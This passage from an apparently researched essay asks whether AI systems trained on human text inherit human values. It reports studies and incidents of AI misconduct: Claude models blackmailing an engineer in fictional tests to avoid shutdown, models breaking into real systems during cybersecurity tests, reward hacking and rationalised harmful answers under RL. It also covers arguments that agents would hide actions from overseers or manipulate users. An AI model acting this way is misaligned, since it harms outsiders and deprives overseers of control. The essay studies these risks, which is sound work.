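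The effect persisted through some later training. All four models had the same supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. The team did not test RLVR, so the experiment does not show what a long period of reward for completed tasks would do.

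Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, studied when in training such text has to appear. They added short first-person moral reflections to about 10% of the training documents, using another model to write the reflections to fit a set of principles. Some models with 3 billion weights were trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and others only near the end. The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fake and must choose between reporting this and keeping the drug available.

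Models trained on the reflections from the start made fewer risky choices and gave truthfulness and justice top priority. Models trained on them only late did no better on the dilemmas than models trained without the reflections. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one.

Tice and colleagues got a different result. Adding their documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, 15.2% of choices were misaligned when the documents were added late, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. The tests may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because many of Tice and colleagues' questions closely matched the documents, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas did not. If early text matters most in unfamiliar situations, that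 would support premise 4, since a takeover would put an AI in a very unfamiliar situation. But these models are small, and answering a multiple-choice dilemma is very different from controlling the world.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's production Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training after pretraining had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which covered conversations but hardly any work with software tools. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on its pretraining, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and continued it the way science fiction often does. In a related test, the model was more willing to sabotage research when the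 AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, along with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models' behavior kept getting better during it. The tendency to blackmail probably came from human fiction.

### What later training can undo

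Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had much less success in making values last. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly and has no rules about cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They trained a base model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not favour either motive.

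When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation, and both could still recall the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

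RL also weakened the effect, even when its examples favoured neither motive. When a different model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after supervised fine-tuning but only 8% after RL. When it reasoned first, RL weakened the effect only slightly, but the model still sometimes quoted the charter accurately and then picked the cheapest crew. This is a small-scale example of the gap between having human concepts and wanting what humans want. Questions about the model's values alone would not have revealed it.

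Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined what happens when RL rewards cheating. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written principles that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used RL on programming tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developers did not intend. They measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38% after the RL. The models trained on the principles also learned to cheat, and adding rewards for following the principles during the RL did not reduce their cheating.

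Some of the training's effect survived. On tasks unlike the programming ones, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful", the models trained on the principles still cheated less than the original model. The effect was uneven and depended on how closely a new task resembled the ones on which cheating had been rewarded.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with principles had reached 60% by then, and they caught up by step 120. The principles had more influence on how the models explained themselves than on what they finally did. The models with principles argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply in 92% of the cases where they went on to answer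 harmfully, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way in 34% of such cases, and often just treated the request as a technical problem.

Learning to reward hack may also make a model more focused on its grader. OpenAI researchers use the term reward-seeking for a broader tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. A model can cheat without this tendency, for instance by learning to skip every difficult test out of habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to change models' beliefs about their graders, and measured how much the models' behaviour changed in response. Two large open models became more sensitive to these beliefs after RL had taught them to cheat on programming tasks. A motive like this would offer little reassurance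 after an AI takeover, because the AI could then control the grader.

These experiments tried to undo values that researchers had recently added, often with small amounts of synthetic text. Human desires absorbed from trillions of tokens might be much harder to remove. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models resist further training and drift back towards habits learned in pretraining. The results therefore don't refute premise 4, but they do mean that nobody can establish it by asking a model what it values, and that RL can quickly override a value when it rewards the opposite.

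### The drives that automated tasks reward

Tom Davidson's case for preferring AI takeover to human takeover relies partly on how well current models behave. But in his essay for Forethought, he warns against simply projecting this behaviour into the future. He writes that internet text is running out, so a large share of future training may consist of games, programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. Such training would reward whatever makes an AI productive. His examples include making progress minute by minute, writing well-organised code, using resources well, and disliking it when the clock shows a task is running late.

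Many people have these drives, and there is nothing cruel about them. They are useful mainly because people also want what the work produces. An AI that kept only the drives might fill the future with tidy code and projects finished on time that benefited nobody. Davidson thinks such systems would still care somewhat about being helpful, honest and harmless, because developers would also train for that. He expects them to waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards. He also expects training to vary by industry, with more training in kindness for an AI counsellor than for an AI that manages logistics.

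Byrnes expects the same trend to have worse results. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice when circumstances change, nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as incoherent or grumpy replies. Pretraining produces a lot of the first kind and little of the second, because kind people in internet text seldom turn out to be plotting. RLHF removes most of the third kind, but it leaves the ratio of the first two unchanged, because they look the same to the person giving the reward. If pretraining gave 60% reliable niceness and 3% treacherous niceness, removing everything else would leave about 95% and 5%, the same 20 to 1 ratio.

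RLVR then selects for success by any means the scoring allows. Byrnes thinks this increases the treacherous share, since a system willing to lie or cheat has more ways to succeed. He describes this as an exchange rate between gains in competence and growth in the treacherous share. Fixing faulty tasks that reward cheating would lower the rate, but he doubts it can reach zero, because almost any task would go better with more resources and power.

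His evidence for the last stage is fairly thin. It consists of a general argument about searching for outcomes and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Nobody has measured how much of the models' niceness is treacherous, and treacherous niceness is by definition hard to observe. The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues supports the narrower claim that RL teaches cheating when cheating is rewarded, but cheating on a programming test is very different from planning to betray everyone.

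But developers choose the tasks and rewards, and can use them to steer a model's values. Davidson suggests training a programming AI in a virtual company, where graders would sometimes check how it treated colleagues and customers. Kutasov and colleagues show that well-chosen data can have a large effect. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in situations very similar to the test, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well and improved behaviour more broadly.

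In another reply, a commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that RL applied to a language model might produce an AI that searches for outcomes but has human-like goals, because it started by imitating people. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which language models develop science on their own for centuries inside a sealed box. He argues that they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on what works, and that over time this selection would dilute the influence of pretraining.

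Deliberate steering by developers seems the better answer to Byrnes, but it gives limited support to the inheritance argument, which was meant to hold even if alignment failed. If an AI is kind because its developers designed good tasks and caught the bad ones, its kindness depends on alignment having at least partly succeeded. Human text still helps by giving the model a concept of kindness and many examples to draw on, but it is no longer enough by itself to make the model kind.

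### Recklessness in the cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Accidents provide some of the best evidence about models' motives outside purpose-built experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of their instructions defined which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

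Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The clearest case was Claude Mythos 5. When investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Investigators also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the incident, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model admitted the target might be real from about 11% to 88%,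 but barely changed how often it went outside its permitted environment. It abandoned its original approach only when it was told outright in a message that the system was real.

The model seems to have kept going partly because of momentum. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when given right before the next action, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier. In another incident, a different model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most replays from the same point.

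Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, and no attempt to coordinate with other AI systems or evade oversight. At least in these cases, this fits a strong drive to finish the task and too little concern for outsiders better than it fits a hidden plan to gain power. But the investigators relied heavily on the models' own accounts, which they warn are incomplete, and Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that its operators would not read the answer. Even an AI that doesn't want power for its own sake can be dangerous if it will take whatever access a task seems to need.

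We also can't tell from the incidents whether the recklessness came from human text or from RL. Human writing is full of people explaining away inconvenient evidence to finish a job, but the models trained by Khursheed and colleagues also did this when RL rewarded them for breaking their rules. Anthropic looked for the cause in its training but found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared during RL, but it did not become more common as RL went on, and adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

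## Reinforcement learning without human data

When a language model cheats or explains away evidence, the habit could have come from human writing, from its rewards, or from both. A system trained without human examples learns only from its rewards and its environment, so it shows more clearly what reinforcement learning produces by itself. The best-known such system is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017.

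### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability P(a) for each legal move a, which serves as a first guess about what to play. It also outputs v, a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 lines of play from the current position. Within each simulation, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

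Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average forecast for the positions the search has reached through move a, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n(a) is the number that tried move a, and c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore favours moves that have led to good positions and rarely tried moves with a high first guess. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result, unless the game is over, in which case the rules determine the real result. The program then updates the averages for every move along that line.

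Next it draws a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of simulations that tried each one. It plays the other side in the same way until the game ends with a result z of 1, 0 or −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a),

where π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, and the second pulls the first guess towards the moves that the search favoured. Suppose the network gave a capture 70% and a retreat 30%, but the search spent 200 simulations on the capture and 600 on the retreat. The new targets are 25% and 75%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

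This can turn random play into skilled play because finished games have real results. Early on, the search can find a checkmate only when it is a move or two away. The network learns what such positions look like, which lets the search evaluate slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

For chess, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate about 44 million games in nine hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 games to 8, and its own predecessor at Go by 60 to 40. Critics objected that the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move, handicapped Stockfish. In a later 1,000-game match under more normal conditions,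 AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero was much more selective about which positions it examined.

No step in this loop introduces human values. The initial weights are random, the search only counts simulations and averages forecasts, the opponent is the program itself, and the update uses only game results and search counts. People did write the rules of the game and the reward function. The rules determine which skills are useful, but only the reward function gives the program a goal. If the developers had swapped the rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the same algorithm would have learned to get its own king checkmated. Researchers later found some human chess concepts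 inside AlphaZero, but these concepts are about how to win.

DeepMind's Go program became stronger when it stopped learning from human games. The earlier AlphaGo had learned from databases of those games because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used only self-play. Huang and Lin, who are investors in a company built on this idea, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A lead of 1,300 points means an expected score of over 99.9%. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so self-play may not account for the whole gain. But DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves, and the self-taught version was beating it within a day. For games like Go, at least, developers had a practical reason to leave out human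 examples.

### Systems called "zero" that start from human text

DeepMind went back to human data for harder problems. AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating recorded human games, and a penalty then kept it close to human play during RL. DeepMind used human data because StarCraft offers so many possible actions that random play almost never finds a good strategy.

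Unlike AlphaZero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, started as a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The developers gave it no worked examples before RL. They rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Without pretraining, the network would have had almost no chance of giving a correct answer for the algorithm to reward.

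The Absolute Zero Reasoner, also from 2025, uses no human-written problems either. One model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, for example by predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. A computer runs the code to check each answer. The model also earns a reward for each puzzle it sets. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the puzzle, but a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. This pushes the model towards puzzles that are difficult but solvable.

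This model also started from human text, and its output sometimes reflected that. A version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Nothing in the puzzles or the scoring mentioned people. The boast most likely came from pretraining, since boasts like this are common in stories about machines.

| System | Human text in pretraining | Human examples of the task | Source of the reward |
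|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | Yes | Result of the game |
| AlphaStar | No | Yes | Mainly the result of the game |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Result of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | None in the RL stage | Automatic checks of answers and format |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Yes | None in the RL stage | Running the code |

Of these systems, only AlphaZero was trained without human data. If R1-Zero or the Absolute Zero Reasoner behaves decently, the inheritance argument can explain this, because both learned from human writing first. But AlphaZero's behaviour shows very little about values, because it can only choose moves in a board game.

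### Rewards taken from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to take this approach beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience", which still allows for some human data. Such an agent would act on the world directly and learn continuously over months or years rather than in short conversations. It would plan in whatever way worked best, which might not resemble human reasoning.

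Outside a game, an agent needs a reward other than the game's result. Silver and Sutton point out that any of the world's many measurable quantities could serve, such as profit, exam results, energy use or heart rate. They accept that an agent optimizing only one of them would not do whatever its user asked. They therefore propose using a neural network as the reward function, which would combine different measurements depending on the user's goal. It might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, and exam results for someone learning Spanish.

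Users could also report how satisfied they were, and the reward function would change in response. In the simplest version, the reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀, where each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. The agent learns to increase the total, while a second learning process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton hope this would let a small amount of human data guide a great deal of learning that uses none.

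This would let human preferences influence training, which they did not do for AlphaZero. But it is very different from pretraining on human text, which teaches a language model to produce what people write, including their expressions of kindness and remorse. An experiential agent would learn only which of its actions raise a number, even if people had helped to choose that number.

### Ineffable Intelligence

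Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this approach. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. This was Europe's largest seed round to date. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also investing and offers the startups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

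The company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the investment, say the plan involves no pretraining, imitation or human data. This plan goes further than the 2025 paper. If the company succeeds, premise 1 of the inheritance argument, that developers will train transformative AI largely on human data, will be false for its system.

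Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, that four of the new recruits had come from DeepMind. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how useful human games were when random exploration failed.

According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, the company had not released a paper, benchmark result or public demonstration as of November 2026. Silver has predicted very strong evidence for the approach by about October 2027. FutureSearch's summary of interviews with Silver and his colleague Lasse Espeholt describes plans for large simulated worlds in which millions of agents interact under realistic physics. The founders hope that simple objectives will lead the agents to develop trade, communication and tool use.

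The same summary contains what appears to be Ineffable's most specific safety commitment, which is to keep its agents in simulation until there is enough evidence that they are safe and capable. This is a sensible rule for when to release a system, but it does not specify the agents' reward function or how anyone would find out what the agents had come to want.

Sutton has his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The founders also want agents to learn from their own experience rather than from people, but they are more sceptical about simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

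### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system satisfies its reward function as written but doesn't do what its designers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They expected it to learn to race, but it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

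In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct during training, but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it after training, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common, but the researchers had to know what to vary.

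Steven Byrnes describes how this can happen inside an agent in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). When an agent plans, it can't use the reward function to score events that have not happened yet, so it relies on a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be, much as AlphaZero's search relies on its forecast v. Training keeps the estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can diverge in new ones. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned judgment is against taking it, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an alcohol addiction take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

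That is good for the person, but a designer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would be alarmed to see the agent edit it. Later training can correct a bad estimate only after the agent has acted on it, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to computers outside its developers' control.

Chess largely avoids both problems. Checkmate is exactly what the designers wanted, and the program can play millions more games to correct its forecasts. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that RL from scratch succeeded in games partly because it was easy to write a reward that nobody could cheat. Such a reward is harder to write for fitness or scientific progress. Goal misgeneralisation also limits what Ineffable could learn from good behaviour in simulation, because the system may have learned a goal that leads to the intended behaviour there but not in the real world.

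### Whether adjustable rewards would solve the problem

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from this kind of agent, but he doesn't think they have a workable outline for controlling it. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint-shaking machine, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could gather money by any means and bribe the examiner. The agent would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

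He expects adjustable weights to make little difference. If every combination of the 100 measurements rewards dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent, even a clever way of choosing among them cannot find a safe one. Adding the user's satisfaction as another measurement gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user. The Nautilus essay *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* similarly argues that human values are too complex to write into a reward by hand, and that nobody is close to being able to infer them fully from behaviour.

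In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver replied that the reward would keep changing. In his example, if an agent whose overall aim is to support human well-being started making too many paperclips, people would become distressed, the agent would detect this, and the combination of rewards would change before much harm was done. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed a great deal of research. The 2025 paper also notes that experiments in the physical world take time, which could slow such agents down.

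This is a reasonable description of how developers already fix faulty agents. They could have stopped the boat from circling by changing how the game awarded points. Byrnes accepts that such fixes will keep working for some time and will make the agents profitable. He thinks they will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction. The agent would then treat a developer who might change its reward as one more obstacle and plan around the correction, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

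A commenter offered a better reply, which doesn't depend on people noticing the problem in time. An agent that games its rewards would write research papers that look good but are wrong, and software that passes its tests but doesn't work. So developers might have to solve specification gaming before they could build anything extremely capable, and the solution could also help with alignment.

Byrnes answered that developers could reward results only after verifying them. They could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, then wait to press a reward button until the money was in the bank and had passed every check. The agent would gain real competence, but it would learn to want the button pressed. He compared this to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug, which works until that person can seize the supply. The method also fails for alignment research, because bad arguments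 can persuade experts, and waiting doesn't reliably expose those arguments.

The commenter still thought that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. If that is true of many scientific questions, as it may be, AI systems could do a lot of useful safety work before the corrections stop working. Another participant asked how capable the agents will be when that happens. If it happens early, the failures will be obvious and developers will have to deal with them. The danger is greatest if it happens after AI can automate AI research but before it can reliably automate alignment research.

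Byrnes makes a convincing case that the published plan is incomplete, but he is more confident than the evidence allows about what would happen. He considers it almost certain that a powerful agent of this kind would only pretend to be kind unless someone invents a new technique. Nobody has built an agent that learned from scratch to plan over years in the real world, so the evidence comes from arguments about algorithms and from failures in simple games. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, and he is working on finding one.

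One possible solution is to have a language model judge the agent's actions. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that specification failures will return because reward functions are written in code rather than ordinary language, and a language model could apply instructions in ordinary language. But Byrnes expects the agent to find and exploit the judge's mistakes, as it would with any other learned reward. The judge would also bring a large amount of human text back into the training, so the developer would no longer be working without human data.

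### Knowing what people value without valuing it

An agent that had to deal with people would learn a lot about them. In Byrnes's example, an observer who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue there get some, and that nobody minds. This knowledge gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. Most people would also be somewhat inclined to copy others, especially those they admire, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that an RL agent would lack unless someone built them in.

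The same applies to knowledge about what people value. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction would have good reason to learn what satisfies people, what frightens them and which lies they believe. This knowledge would help it earn the reward, whether honestly or by cheating.

So only a weak version of the inheritance argument's premise 2 holds. An experienced agent of this kind would probably have learned many human concepts from watching people, but its training does not favour human wants over any others that earn the same reward. Developers could try to change this by rewarding the agent for how well people's lives went. If that worked, the agent might care about people, but its concern would come from successful alignment rather than from human data.

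## Brain-like designs and world-model agents

People also learn from rewards, and most of them come to care about at least some other people. A machine built like a brain might still lack human-like values, because "brain-like" usually describes how a machine learns, and the brain's machinery for learning seems to be largely separate from whatever makes people want food, company or approval. Engineers could copy the learning machinery without copying the source of those desires.

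### The brain as a learner with a built-in reward function

Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do what people and societies do, such as inventing science from nothing or seeing a big project through. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he clarifies that such an AI need not simulate the electrical spikes of neurons and is not a copy of anyone's brain.

In his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the hippocampus. It learns from scratch, so it starts out random or empty, like an untrained neural network, and acquires its content over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which contain the innate drives that make eating good when a person is hungry and make pain bad.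 Its signals act as a reward function.

For example, a baby's cortex has no concept of a biscuit. When the baby tastes one while hungry, the steering system responds to the sugar, and the learning system starts to assign value to whatever led to it. A few years later the child wants biscuits, knows which cupboard they are in and has a plan for reaching it, even though the steering system has no concept of a cupboard.

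Anatomy gives this division some support. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but the greatest variety of neuron types is in deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. We would expect this if the learning areas repeat one general design many times while the steering areas contain many small circuits with specific jobs. The division is still a hypothesis. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses it and predicts that research on the steering system will produce some of the most useful insights for alignment.

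If Byrnes is right, a researcher could discover how the cortex learns without finding out anything about the hypothalamus. The resulting program would still need a reward function, and its programmers could choose company profits or points in a game. The AI would then have brain-like abilities but could want things that no person has ever wanted.

Minai (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that no agent could succeed in a complicated, dangerous world without curiosity, self-preservation and goals of its own. Byrnes agrees about curiosity. But Minai's list doesn't include kindness, and Byrnes points to highly capable sociopaths as proof that people can be competent without kindness. A brain-like AGI might therefore share a few human drives, chosen because they help it get things done.

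Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle, and that people should expect no more from such agents than from "well-behaved humans and trained animals". Even that may be too much to expect by default, because good behavior in people and trained dogs builds on social drives that these agents may lack.

### Ahmed in the queue

In Byrnes's example of Ahmed in the ice cream queue, an observer without social drives learns only facts, and none of them gives it a reason to join the queue unless it already likes ice cream. A robot that runs on electricity would learn more about queues but would not join this one.

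Byrnes compares this to watching a waterfall, which teaches people what water does at a cliff edge but doesn't make them want to jump. Ahmed, unlike the water, has a mind, but working out what he believes, hopes and fears still only gives the observer facts about him. Hunters and soldiers, for example, make such inferences about the animals and people they are about to kill.

Most people would react to Ahmed differently. They might feel sorry for him because he looks sad, or decide that ice cream is for losers because Ahmed is eating it. Either reaction changes what they want and comes from an innate concern with other people and with fitting in. Byrnes thinks people mistake this concern for a natural result of understanding others because nearly everyone has it.

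An anthropologist can learn exactly when a village expects gifts, and what happens to people who don't give them, without feeling any obligation to give one. Similarly, a brain-like AGI with no social drives could understand human concepts and know every human custom without wanting what humans want.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful view. People constantly simulate one another to get along, and they often enjoy doing what they expect someone else would like, even if that person is a stranger. If simulating people and wanting to please them go together, an AI that became better at predicting people would also become kinder.

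Byrnes would attribute the pleasant feeling to a social drive rather than to the simulation. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and, in his view, only made them better at faking it. A con artist also needs to understand very well what the victim would like. The hypothesis may still describe most people correctly, since Byrnes thinks human sympathy involves briefly simulating another person's feelings. But the simulation has to be connected to the reward system, and a machine's designers might never make that connection.

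Byrnes also says he has argued with Matthew Barnett about whether cooperation becomes a habit. Barnett's essay on unaligned AI is the main source for the inheritance argument. If cooperating served their own interests in 95% of situations, many people would also cooperate in the other 5%, out of pride or because they want to be decent. Byrnes expects an agent without social drives to tell the two kinds of situation apart and betray people when that serves its interests. A chance to seize power safely would be one such situation.

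### Writing social drives into the reward function

Programmers can put anything in the reward slot, so they could try to put good drives there. Byrnes thinks this gives them an advantage over evolution, which could only select drives indirectly. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If researchers could work out what those lines do, they might write something similar.

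His most recent attempt, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), starts from four human drives, which differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person's feelings are about you.

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How they feel | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer |
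| How they feel about you | Approval Reward: wanting them to like you | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave out the two hostile drives. An AI could stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims, without any spite. However, he worries that removing a major emotion could interfere with how sympathy works.

Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. A powerful AI that wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace them with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* gives the example of talking to a woman called Zoe. You feel good when she is paying attention to you and seems pleased, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. Over time, you get the same feeling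 even when she isn't there. People take pride in being honest or considerate, and many would be ashamed to drug someone to make them happy.

These drives are hard to program because they respond to the agent's thoughts. Most RL reward functions score what an agent does, and Byrnes argues that such a score can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". Sympathy Reward depends on the agent's belief that a friend is happy, so the reward code has to find the pattern that represents this belief in a huge learned network. Byrnes tentatively proposes having the AI watch large amounts of video until it forms its own concepts of human emotions, which programmers would then locate and label. The AI would also talk to real people who praised its good work, and the programmers would choose whose praise counted.

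Even if that worked, the drives might attach to the wrong things. People feel sympathy for family members and none for bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An AI whose drives were misdirected might ignore human suffering, or devote enormous resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

The drives might also fail once the AI became powerful. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than people might know it would never be caught. But Byrnes also worries about being caught in lies the other person wouldn't mind, and he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests to him that his honesty is mostly pride in being an honest person. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power. He concludes that some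 virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motivation system has the right structure.

This is important for comparing takeovers, since an AI that had taken over would be in that position. But one ruler's good behaviour is weak evidence, because even Lee had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments.

An AI that wanted approval might also learn to seem honest without being honest. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn, because the listener's reaction depends on how honest the speaker appears. He therefore looks for another route to honesty, and gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob might do this because people he admires love wine. Or he might love the taste first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being like them. Similarly, an AI that innately hated confusion and enjoyed understanding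 things might come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it.

Byrnes's favourite plan is to build such an AI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", and ask it how to protect the world from more dangerous AIs. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

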